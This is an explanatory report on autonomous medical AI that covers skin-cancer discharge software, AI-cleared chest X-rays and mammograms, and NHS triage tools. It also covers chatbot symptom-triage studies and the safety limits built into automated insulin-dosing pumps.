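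A second read also takes up appointments and money. The research body NIHR ARC KSS found that second readers overturned 36% of the discharges DERM proposed, and that hospitals then discharged 41% of those patients anyway. Skin Analytics estimates that dropping the second read saves a trust with 10,000 referrals about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000. NICE's assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. In the worked example, with a quarter of lesions ineligible, that would catch about 11 more cancers, using about 80 appointments and £5,000 for each one. Many people would think that worthwhile for a melanoma, but it is harder to justify for a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma, particularly if other patients with cancer are waiting for those appointments.

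The NHS is expanding the service regardless. Twenty-five trusts already use DERM, and *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 trusts in the region are adopting it from autumn 2026, which will extend it to another 9 million people. The company has also released a version for ordinary smartphones that needs no magnifying lens, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care*. This version also has a Class III mark, but NICE's evidence came from magnified images and is therefore a weak guide to how the new version will perform.

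### Darker skin and rare cancers

Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people, so almost all the evidence on DERM comes from people with white skin. One of the studies that NICE cites had no participants with black skin, and another had 1%. The company's data show no missed cancers in people with the two darkest skin types, but NICE considered the numbers too small.

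NICE's answer was to stop the software from discharging patients with the two darkest skin types on its own. Skin Analytics' system can automatically send these patients to a clinician when DERM would otherwise have discharged them. The company says this typically affects only 2–4% of patients, so it adds little work for clinicians. The safeguard depends on somebody recording the skin type correctly, and NICE's experts would prefer studies to measure skin color with an instrument.

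Rare cancers are harder to exclude because nobody knows in advance who has one. DERM has no category for Merkel cell carcinoma, for example, so a patient who has it will be referred only if the software classifies it as another dangerous lesion. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a study of DERM at two NHS trusts, included 1,150 confirmed cancers, 19 of them rare types. The newer of the two versions tested referred every cancer it assessed. Even referring all 19 rare cancers would be compatible with missing up to 15% of rare cancers in general.

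### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink signs off an adult's chest X-ray only if it finds nothing abnormal. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist, with any of 75 possible findings marked. This avoids part of the problem with IDx-DR, which can clear a patient who has glaucoma because it doesn't check for glaucoma.

The Lithuanian company Oxipit received a Class IIb certificate for ChestLink in 2022, the first for autonomous chest X-ray analysis, and the Swedish firm Sectra completed its purchase of the company in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Before the software reports on patients, Oxipit runs it on up to about two years of a hospital's old films and reports to estimate what share of the normal films it could identify with high certainty. This is an easy way to test the software on local patients and equipment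 before anyone depends on it, although errors in the old reports can make the software's errors harder to detect.

Oxipit estimates that ChestLink could automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting. The upper end would be difficult to reach in a general hospital. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a UK test of ChestLink on 82,761 chest X-rays. Clinicians had judged only 45% of them normal, so even perfect software could have cleared at most 45%.

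The share should be higher at Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year and uses ChestLink for preventive checkups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Most of these people are presumably well, so there is less disease to miss. In Norway, the Vestre Viken hospital trust chose a more cautious pilot, in which ChestLink drafts reports on normal X-rays for radiologists.

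### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The best evidence on AI-only reading in breast screening comes from Córdoba, Spain, where researchers used two methods to assess 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. In the standard method, two radiologists read every exam. In the other, the program Transpara cleared the low-risk exams alone, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Because every woman also had the standard reading, the researchers could see which cancers the AI method would have missed.

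| | Two radiologists | AI clears low-risk exams |
|---|---|---|
| Exams radiologists read | All | 36% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that the AI method found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women. The extra cancers can't have come from the exams that Transpara cleared, so they show that radiologists read the remaining exams better with its help. They don't show that clearing the other exams was harmless.

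The number of missed cancers matters more for deciding whether software may tell a patient that nothing is wrong. The AI method missed 11 cancers and the standard method missed 54, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. Even if all 11 were among the roughly 19,900 exams that the software cleared, that would be one missed cancer per 1,800 cleared exams. In 10 of the 11 cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, so most were probably hard to see. This record is better than the older studies would suggest, but it excludes cancers that both methods missed.

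ScreenPoint Medical states that neither the US clearance nor the European certificate for its Transpara software covers AI-only reading. Vara has a European certificate for AI-only reading, but its headline study, PRAIM, tested a different mode, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. In that German study, radiologists still read the exams. They found more cancers with AI than without (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000), which is encouraging but doesn't measure what happens when no radiologist reads the exam.

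Under Vara's certificate, at least one radiologist must read every exam that the software doesn't clear. A monitoring system sets the cutoff for each clinic and checks for changes in equipment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. A cutoff that works in one clinic may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software alongside normal care at 12 NHS sites, they had to reset its cutoff because the live images differed from the earlier ones.

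### How would anyone find out about a missed cancer?

A patient whom DERM discharges has no further appointment for the lesion. The advice to keep watching it makes the patient, who has just received a reassuring result, responsible for catching any mistake.

The simplest check is to count the patients who come back. In the study at two NHS trusts, no one whom DERM had discharged returned with a cancer in the same lesion. But this count includes only people who notice a change and return to the same service before the study ends. Some patients move away, and others put off another visit because they believe they are fine.

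Rereading a random sample of cleared cases finds very few missed cancers. At the miss rate in the worked example, dermatologists would have to reread about 4,800 cases to find 10.

Cancer registries look more promising. England's national registry records diagnoses wherever they are made, and NICE names it as a possible source of data. Matching every discharged patient against it after one, two and three years would require no appointments and wouldn't depend on patients returning to the same hospital. But this would be slow, and some of the cancers it found would have developed after discharge.

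This matters more as hospitals stop using second reads. McLauchlan and colleagues included only lesions that a dermatologist had also reviewed, because otherwise they would seldom have known whether a benign result was right. That kind of study excludes patients whom the software discharges without a dermatologist's review, so the company's best evidence doesn't cover them.

Breast screening has a better way to check all-clear results because women return every few years and programs count interval cancers, the ones that appear between screens. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. Over two years there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. A human still read every mammogram in that trial, but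 the same count would work for checking AI-only reading.

Long follow-up can also make a large difference to accuracy figures. The study of Google's software followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later. By that measure, the first radiologist's sensitivity was 44% and the software's was 54%. Some of those cancers probably weren't visible at screening. Still, a sensitivity of 97% measured against what doctors found soon after referral would probably fall if someone checked the patients again three years later.

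### Why countries have answered differently

In 2018 the United States let software screen by itself for diabetic eye disease but hasn't done the same for suspected skin cancer. In 2026 the FDA moved skin-lesion software from its highest risk class to the middle one. Its order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, describes the software as an aid for physicians trained in diagnosing skin cancer. Software that discharged patients by itself would have a different intended use and would need its own authorization.

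The two American decisions are consistent if the software is compared with the care patients would otherwise get. Many people with diabetes would have had no eye exam, whereas a person with a suspicious mole would normally see a dermatologist, and a missed melanoma can be fatal.

In England, the alternative to being cleared by software is often a long wait. About 120,000 people referred with suspected skin cancer in 2023/24 didn't get an answer within the 28-day standard, and at least 10 NHS trusts had no consultant dermatologist in 2021. Someone with severe psoriasis may wait longer because people with harmless moles fill the urgent clinics. NHS England counts those delays as harm, which makes a small number of missed cancers easier to accept. The patient representatives on NICE's committee were less willing to accept missed cancers and preferred a face-to-face examination.

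European rules also allow oversight without a human check of each case. The EU's AI Act requires continuous human oversight of high-risk systems, and Vara's monitoring system helped the company meet that requirement, according to MedTech Dive. People monitor the software's overall performance, but no radiologist sees the mammograms it clears.

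## Can software decide how urgently a patient is seen?

Triage software decides how soon patients get care and from whom. It usually has only the patients' own account of their symptoms to work from, whereas software that clears X-rays or moles has an image. It can assign too little urgency (under-triage), for example by telling someone who is having a heart attack to book an appointment for next week, or too much (over-triage), for example by sending an ambulance to someone with heartburn.

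### The question tree behind 111

People in England with an urgent problem can phone 111 or use its website. Most of the staff who answer the phone aren't clinicians. They read out questions from NHS Pathways, a fixed tree of questions and advice written by a team of paramedics, nurses and doctors. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) says in *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* that the system supports more than 15 million calls a year, to 111 and to half of England's ambulance services.

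NHS England's *How it works* explains that questions about threats to life come early in the call, before those about less urgent symptoms. A caller with chest pain, for example, first answers questions that would reveal a collapse or a likely heart attack. If the answers suggest either, the call ends with an ambulance being sent. Otherwise the questions continue until the caller reaches an endpoint, which specifies a type of care and a time limit, such as seeing a family doctor within 24 hours. The system doesn't have to name the disease, because it rules out possibilities in order of urgency and the first one it can't rule out determines how quickly the caller gets help.

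NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device, the lowest risk class (NHS England, *NHS Pathways is a class 1 medical device*), but it has more authority than that status suggests. A call handler with no clinical training has little basis for overruling it, so when a caller's answers lead to an ambulance, the software has in effect decided to send one. Clinicians can advise the handler or take over the call, and they phone some patients back to reassess them. Patients who use the 111 website have no call handler.

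The handlers still have to use some judgment. Turnbull, Prichard and colleagues studied five 111 sites for *Risk work in NHS 111* (2017) and concluded that the system had created a new type of health worker, who manages risk with a computer's help.

The system errs toward urgent care partly because nobody can examine the caller. A doctor might ask a few more questions about a worrying answer and then discount it, but a call handler isn't trained to do that. Missing an emergency also has different consequences from sending a needless ambulance. A missed heart attack can kill the caller, and an inquest may trace the death to a particular question. Sending an ambulance needlessly can delay one for somebody else, who probably never learns why it was late.

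Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues (2013) compared the first four 111 pilot areas with similar areas that didn't have the service. Ambulance callouts rose by 2.9%, while visits to emergency departments didn't change. The study couldn't show how many of the extra callouts were needless, but later research has found triage by non-clinical staff overly cautious. If a stricter question led to an ambulance for one more caller in every 100, about 150,000 more ambulances would be sent each year.

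### Appointments that no receptionist allocates

In English general practice, a receptionist or doctor traditionally sorts requests for appointments. Smart Triage, made by the London company Rapid Health, can sort them and book the appointments itself. Patients answer questions online, by phone or in person, which takes about three and a half minutes on average. The software then rates the urgency of the request and offers suitable appointments. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, in a promotional profile, calls it the only fully autonomous system of its kind in the UK. A competing product's service description, *GP Triage* (2026), makes a very similar claim.

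According to Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), the software follows protocols that clinicians have defined and operates only within rules agreed with each local service. The practice therefore sets part of the limit on what the software may do.

The main evaluation covers one practice, the Groves Medical Centre in Surrey and southwest London, from October 2023 to February 2024. According to Management in Practice, the consultancy Unity Insights carried it out and the regional NHS body Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex paid for it. The software allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement, and the practice received 47% fewer calls at peak hours. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* reports that the average wait for an appointment fell from 11 days to 3.

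Those are large improvements in access, but they don't show how often a patient with a serious illness was seen too late. The practice also lengthened its doctors' appointments from 10 minutes to 15 and says it added no staff. If the doctors worked the same hours, they could see a third fewer patients, so some patients presumably went to nurses, pharmacists or other services instead. Any under-triage would be most likely among those patients, and waiting times don't measure what happened to them.

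The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, is supporting a study that may provide better evidence. ISRCTN's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations* describes a test of whether AI triage reduces delays for requests that practice staff consider urgent. This test bears more directly on safety, but it relies on staff correctly judging which requests are urgent.

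### Limbic Access has less authority than it seems

People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies for treatment of anxiety and depression. About 40% of its services use Limbic Access, a chatbot that collects a patient's details, symptoms and questionnaire scores, according to NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025).

Without staff involvement, the chatbot checks whether patients are the right age and live in the right area, and directs them elsewhere if not. Some services also let it book the first assessment. If a patient reports suicidal intent, it immediately directs them to emergency services and sends the service a crisis alert (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026, *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*). A clinician still carries out the assessment and decides on treatment.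 NICE judged the risk low partly because the chatbot makes no clinical judgment independently of staff. NICE's clinical experts objected to letting software turn people away without a formal assessment, which would conflict with the service's own manual.

In *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (2023), Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues compared 21,568 patients who used a chatbot with 43,294 who came by other routes. Several of the researchers work for Limbic, which sells the chatbot.

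| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Average wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Patients who dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Patients who recovered, among those finishing treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

The shorter assessments are easy to believe, since the clinician starts with the answers already on file. The recovery figures are harder to believe, because a referral form is unlikely to double the recovery rate and the study didn't assign patients to the two groups at random. The researchers adjusted for chatbot users' slightly milder problems, but couldn't adjust for motivation or demographic differences.

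The study's data suggest that such differences matter. A small group of patients used the chatbot but didn't complete the clinical questions, so their clinicians got little of the information that was supposed to explain the benefit. These patients still had a recovery rate of 46.9%, far above the 27.4% for patients who used other routes. Only 153 finished treatment, so the figure is rough, but most of the gap seems to come from something other than the clinical information.

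### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, another London company, offered video appointments with NHS doctors and an app with a symptom-checking chatbot. In June 2018 it announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions modeled on the British family doctors' exam, for which the average pass mark was 72%. The company also reported that, in its own study of 100 invented cases, the software's triage was safe 97% of the time, compared with 93% for doctors.

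The RCGP replied that passing exam questions isn't the same as doing a doctor's job. Writing in *The Lancet* that year, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong objected that doctors, not ordinary users, had entered the symptoms. They found no convincing evidence that the software would beat doctors in realistic conditions, and thought it might do significantly worse.

David Watkins, a cancer specialist who at first posted anonymously, published recordings of Babylon's chatbot missing possible heart attacks and blood clots in the lungs. In 2020 the company publicly called him a troll but conceded that about 20 of his roughly 2,400 tests had found real errors.

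Babylon had registered the chatbot in the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers certify their own products. Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, wrote to Watkins in late 2020 that it shared his concerns, but it left the chatbot on the market. Babylon collapsed in August 2023 after heavy financial losses, not because of the chatbot's triage errors. No regulator had set a limit on how many such errors were acceptable.

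### Testing ChatGPT Health

General-purpose chatbots now reach far more people than Babylon did. Over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a health care provider.

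These chatbots only give advice, and the person asking decides what to do. Nobody has delegated a triage decision to ChatGPT, which can't send an ambulance or move a patient up a waiting list. Leaving the decision to the person asking is a weaker safeguard than a clinician's review, because someone who follows mistaken advice to stay at home may never reach a clinician who could correct it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran each case 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether care would be hard to get. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department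 immediately. Three physicians had agreed on the right answers.

It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed only home care. When home-care cases came without test results or vital signs, it over-triaged 95% of them. In borderline cases, a remark from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms made it more likely to change its recommendation.

The 52% figure that made headlines covers only two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). It represents 33 of 64 answers, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. In the asthma case, the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, and the chatbot repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

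A reviewer for the journal objected that two conditions were too few, and that the 960 answers shouldn't count as separate tests if the variations barely changed the output. The researchers then added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these four conditions. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged about one emergency in six.

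The chatbot's suicide safeguard was less reliable. In one case, a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method. The chatbot displayed its crisis message all 16 times when the case contained only symptoms and history, but never when it also included test results and vital signs. This is a good reason to make such a message a hard stop that extra information can't override.

### The same cases on newer models

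In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the original 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. Their co-author Enrico Coiera had criticized Babylon's evidence in 2018, so the paper wasn't a defense from the industry.

They suspected that the test format had affected the results. The original prompt made the chatbot pick a letter and stopped it from asking questions. The researchers therefore varied both the wording of the case and the form of the answer, and measured under-triage on the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

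| Wording of the case | Model picks a letter | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | 21% | 50% |

Prose answers scored worse, but every answer counted as under-triage in the bottom right cell told the patient to see a doctor that day. The scale had no "today" option, so the judges scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A clinician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe.

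The retest shows that 52% isn't a stable measure of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report. The safety of that advice depends on how well the patient can follow it, and none of the tests continued the conversation past the first answer.

### Did anyone choose a safe rate of under-triage?

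The American College of Surgeons advises that when ambulance crews decide which injured patients should go to a major trauma center, under-triage should stay below 5%, and that over-triage of about 25% to 35% is acceptable to achieve this. These figures are a professional judgment about how many unnecessary trips are worth making to avoid a missed injury. Trauma systems can check whether they meet them because hospital records later show how badly each patient was hurt.

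Clinicians seem to have set the level of caution of the systems in this section through decisions about individual questions and rules, not by choosing an acceptable rate of under-triage. Those decisions imply some rate, but nobody has to state or defend it. NICE asked for more evidence on how Limbic Access affects clinical decisions, administrative work and costs, but didn't set a maximum share of high-risk patients that the software could miss. The chatbot studies measured under-triage but, unlike the trial of IDx-DR, had no pass mark.

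Using the 5% limit from trauma care wouldn't solve the problem. If one 111 caller in 50 had a true emergency, that limit would permit 15,000 missed emergencies a year, which few people would accept from a national phone line. A stricter limit would send out more ambulances, and at some point the resulting delays would harm more patients than the extra caution saved. Finding that point would mean linking triage records to what later happened to callers, including those told to stay at home.

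It would also require agreement on what counts as an emergency. Half of the cases in the ChatGPT Health test had two acceptable answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a physician look again at 15 difficult answers, and the physician's own choice fell within the official range for only 6. Software that under-triages 5% of cases by one doctor's standard could have a much higher or lower rate by another's.

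### What patients leave out

A randomized study shows how much a patient's incomplete account can limit these systems. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches.

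When given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse than it at naming conditions.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and only 7 of these people mentioned more symptoms later. Two people described nearly the same signs of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

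The models were from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, so the exact percentages are out of date. But greater medical knowledge may not close the gap, because these models could already identify the conditions when given the full facts. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and a person in real pain might describe it better or be too frightened to describe it well.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that real patients' messages would probably produce more errors than their tidy written cases, because real messages are vaguer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues replied that a real chatbot can ask questions, which the original test had forbidden. In their retest, 37% of prose answers asked the patient a question. *CARE-Bench* similarly suggests that the best response to a vague complaint may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning. Doctors also work this way, because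 patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

NHS Pathways already asks the questions, so patients don't have to volunteer the information. This helps find symptoms the caller has noticed but not mentioned, but not problems the caller hasn't noticed, such as a falling oxygen level. Utah's renewal software could miss a patient's slowly failing kidneys for the same reason. Human triage by phone is also limited in this way, although a nurse may hear that a caller is short of breath. Finding these problems takes a measurement, such as a ketone test or an oxygen reading, or someone who can examine the patient.

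## How is an insulin-dosing algorithm kept within safe limits?

An automated insulin pump uses a sensor under the skin to measure glucose every five minutes, so it doesn't depend on what the patient thinks to mention. After each reading, software predicts glucose levels over the next half hour or more and sets the pump to give more insulin, less or none, making 288 dosing decisions a day.

Most users of insulin-dosing algorithms have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. Without enough insulin, glucose rises, and a patient who gets none for some hours can develop ketoacidosis. Too much insulin can push glucose so low that the patient becomes confused, has a seizure or dies. Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), and "time in range" is the share of the day a patient spends there. They also use HbA1c, a blood test that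 reflects average glucose over the past two to three months. According to *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022), only about 20% of US patients with type 1 diabetes reach the goal of an HbA1c below 7%.

### One correction dose, with numbers

A pump gives background insulin slowly all day, plus larger doses to cover meals or bring down high glucose. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the background rate is one unit an hour. Two hours after lunch, the sensor reads 180 mg/dL and is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose by roughly 10 minutes, so the patient's blood glucose is probably about 200 mg/dL.

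If the rise continues, the sensor will read 240 in half an hour. To bring that down to a target of 110, the patient needs 2.6 units of insulin. About one unit from the lunch dose hasn't acted yet, so the software subtracts it and gets 1.6. A cautious algorithm then delivers only part of that, say 60%, or about one unit.

Forty minutes later the patient is cycling home. The sensor now reads 120 and is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, so blood glucose is already about 100, and at that rate the sensor will read 60 in half an hour. The pump stops the background insulin, but it can't remove the insulin it has already given. If 1.3 units are still active, they could lower glucose by another 65. Stopping the pump for half an hour withholds only half a unit, most of which would not have acted until later. The patient needs to eat some sugar. If the software had given the full 1.6 units, the extra insulin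 could have lowered glucose by about 30 more.

### Stopping insulin came before giving it

The same patient shows why companies first let software withhold insulin. If glucose is steady at 120 and the software wrongly stops the pump for two hours, the patient misses two units and glucose rises to about 220, which is unpleasant but easy to correct. If the software wrongly gives two extra units, glucose falls toward 20, which can kill.

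Some insulin pumps can stop delivery on their own. Medtronic, a medical device maker, began selling one in Europe in 2009 and in the United States in 2013. It stopped insulin for up to two hours if glucose fell to a preset level and the user didn't respond. Later pumps acted on predicted glucose levels. *Current Diabetes Technology* describes a feature that stops insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose is predicted to reach the preset low and restarts it once glucose recovers.

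Researchers had been working on both powers at once. According to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, a European project to build a pump that also gave insulin began in 2000, and a 2008 trial showed better overnight glucose control with such a system. The first one reached the market eight years after that trial, so the order of release probably had more to do with risk than with what engineers could build.

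| What the software may do | Example | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop insulin at low glucose, or shortly before | Early Medtronic pumps | Sets background rates and gives every meal and correction dose |
| Adjust background insulin every five minutes | MiniMed 670G | Counts carbohydrates, gives meal and correction doses |
| Give correction doses as well | Control-IQ, MiniMed 780G | Counts carbohydrates and gives meal doses |
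| Work out every dose | iLet bionic pancreas | Announces meals as "usual for me", "more" or "less" |
| Handle meals without an announcement | MiniMed Vivera, in trials | Looks after the pump, sensor and insulin supply |

The FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate code for the most limited controllers, which may only suspend and resume insulin. In February, the FDA (2026) cleared Medtronic software that includes this function.

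### Limits on the dose, the target and the data

According to Tandem's user guide, its Control-IQ software gives at most one automatic correction an hour. Each correction is 60% of the calculated dose, up to a maximum of 6 units. Giving less than the full dose leaves room for error in the forecast, and the hourly limit gives each correction time to affect the readings before the next one.

The 6-unit cap is the weakest of the three. For the patient in the example, 6 units would lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. A small child may need only a third as much insulin for the same effect, so a cap that is already high for an adult offers a child almost no protection.

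Clinicians can also loosen some caps. The twiist system, from Sequel Med Tech, has a maximum background insulin rate for each user. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that clinicians who know the system raise this maximum so that the software can bring down high glucose quickly, even in people who rarely give themselves meal doses. This may well be good treatment, but it lets the software deliver insulin at a higher rate than the original setting allowed, without any change to the code.

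Restricted targets leave a margin for sensor error. If a sensor reads 20% too high, a displayed level of 120 is really 100, while a displayed 90 is really 75, which is close to a low. In the trial by Russell and colleagues, iLet users could choose only targets of 110, 120 or 130. Control-IQ raises its target to 140–160 during exercise, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, and stops background insulin if it predicts a level below 80. In sleep mode it gives no correction doses, presumably because a sleeping user may not notice a low.

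The software should have less control over dosing when sensor data stop arriving. The Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without a reading, according to Innolitics. In that mode it gives no more than the preprogrammed background dose, and it returns to full automation by itself once a valid reading arrives. The iLet continues with a background pattern it has learned and still covers announced meals, but it corrects high glucose only if the user enters a blood test result.

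Most systems can also return to manual control, in which the pump follows a fixed program and the user makes the remaining decisions. Control then passes to the patient, who may be asleep, at school or ill, rather than to a clinician, as it does when the other cases escalate.

### What the FDA requires, and what it leaves open

The FDA authorized Control-IQ through its De Novo pathway in 2019, and the special controls it set apply to every later device of the same type. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates insulin doses and commands a connected pump. "Interoperable" means that different companies can make the sensor, the algorithm and the pump.

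Several of the controls limit which devices, insulins and patients the software may be used with. It may connect only to glucose sensors and insulin pumps that the FDA has cleared for that purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative. The company must name the compatible insulins on the label and, for each one, either have clinical data or justify the lack of it. The label must also rule out use in children, unless evidence shows that they can use the device safely.

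Other controls deal with faults. The company must show that treatment stays safe when the connection drops and when it comes back, and that the software can handle data outside the expected bounds. The software must log every command, confirmation, malfunction, alarm and lost connection so that investigators can work out which part failed. The company also needs a plan for dividing complaints and injury reports among the manufacturers. Without one, the pump company could blame the sensor company and neither would investigate.

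The rule contains no maximum dose, minimum target or pass mark for time in range. It requires clinical performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so the agency judges each company's numbers during its review. A single dose cap would be hard to write because insulin needs vary so much between people. A limit on the rate of severe lows would be easier to write, but the rule only requires the company to report the rate on the label.

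### The MiniMed 670G handed back control too often

The MiniMed 670G was the first pump on the market to adjust background insulin in both directions. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the trial behind its approval, which compared 94 adults and 30 adolescents with their own baselines. After three months, time in range had risen by 5.0 percentage points in adults and 6.8 in adolescents, and HbA1c had fallen by 0.5 and 0.6 points. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention that people get in a trial.

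To keep the 670G in automated mode, users had to prick a finger to calibrate the sensor every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them. The pump left automated mode if a calibration was overdue, if the software flagged the sensor as possibly inaccurate, if glucose stayed very high, or if the dose had been at its upper or lower limit for too long. For some of these problems, it first gave a fixed background dose for up to 90 minutes. After that, users had to fix the problem before automation would resume.

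Each rule was defensible, but *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the system after 12 months and 30% of children after 6 months, mainly because of sensor errors, frequent calibration and too many alarms. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* adds that people with higher HbA1c tended to use the automation less, although they had more to gain from it.

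Switching to manual control protects the patient from a dose based on bad data. But a patient who gets tired of these switches and turns automation off for good loses its protection against low blood sugar, including at night. A safety test that covers only the time when the software is running would miss this risk.

*Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) describes Medtronic's next algorithm, which was much easier to use and took over correction doses as well as background insulin. Newer sensors need little or no routine calibration. The Omnipod 5's limited mode is another improvement, because it restricts the software when data are missing and doesn't require the user to do anything.

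People seem to keep the newer systems on. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed more than 9,000 people and found that the typical user had automation running 94% of the time. However, the analysis included only people with 12 consecutive months of use. This excluded anyone who had quit, so the 94% figure can't be compared with the 33% who gave up the 670G.

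### The Control-IQ and iLet trials

Both systems were tested in randomized trials before they went on general sale. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned two patients to Control-IQ for every one who used a pump and sensor without it. The trial took place at seven US university centers, according to ACP's *Closed-loop system offers better control than pump with sensor, six-month trial finds* (2019). Russell and colleagues used the same ratio to test the iLet at 16 US centers.

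| | Control-IQ | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 168, aged 14 and over | 326, aged 6 to 79 |
| Length | 6 months | 13 weeks |
| Comparison group | Pump and sensor without closed-loop control | Usual way of taking insulin, plus a sensor |
| Time in range | Rose from 61% to 71%; stayed at 59% in the comparison group | 11 points higher than in the comparison group |
| HbA1c, compared with the other group | 0.33 points lower | 0.5 points lower |
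| Severe low glucose | None in either group | 17.7 events per 100 person-years, against 10.8 |

The benefits are well established. An increase of ten or eleven percentage points in time in range is about two and a half more hours a day. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pooled seven randomized trials of Control-IQ, found a similar gain of nearly 12 points. The iLet's result is impressive because 30% of its comparison group already used another automated system. When Russell and colleagues excluded everyone who had used one before the trial, the difference in HbA1c grew to 0.6 percentage points.

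There is much less evidence on severe lows. In the iLet trial, a low counted as severe if the patient was too confused to treat it without help. The rates in the table correspond to only about 10 events in the iLet group and 3 in the smaller comparison group. Chance could easily produce that difference (P = 0.39), but the trial had too few events to rule out a real increase. If the rates were accurate, the iLet would cause one extra severe low for roughly every 14 years of use.

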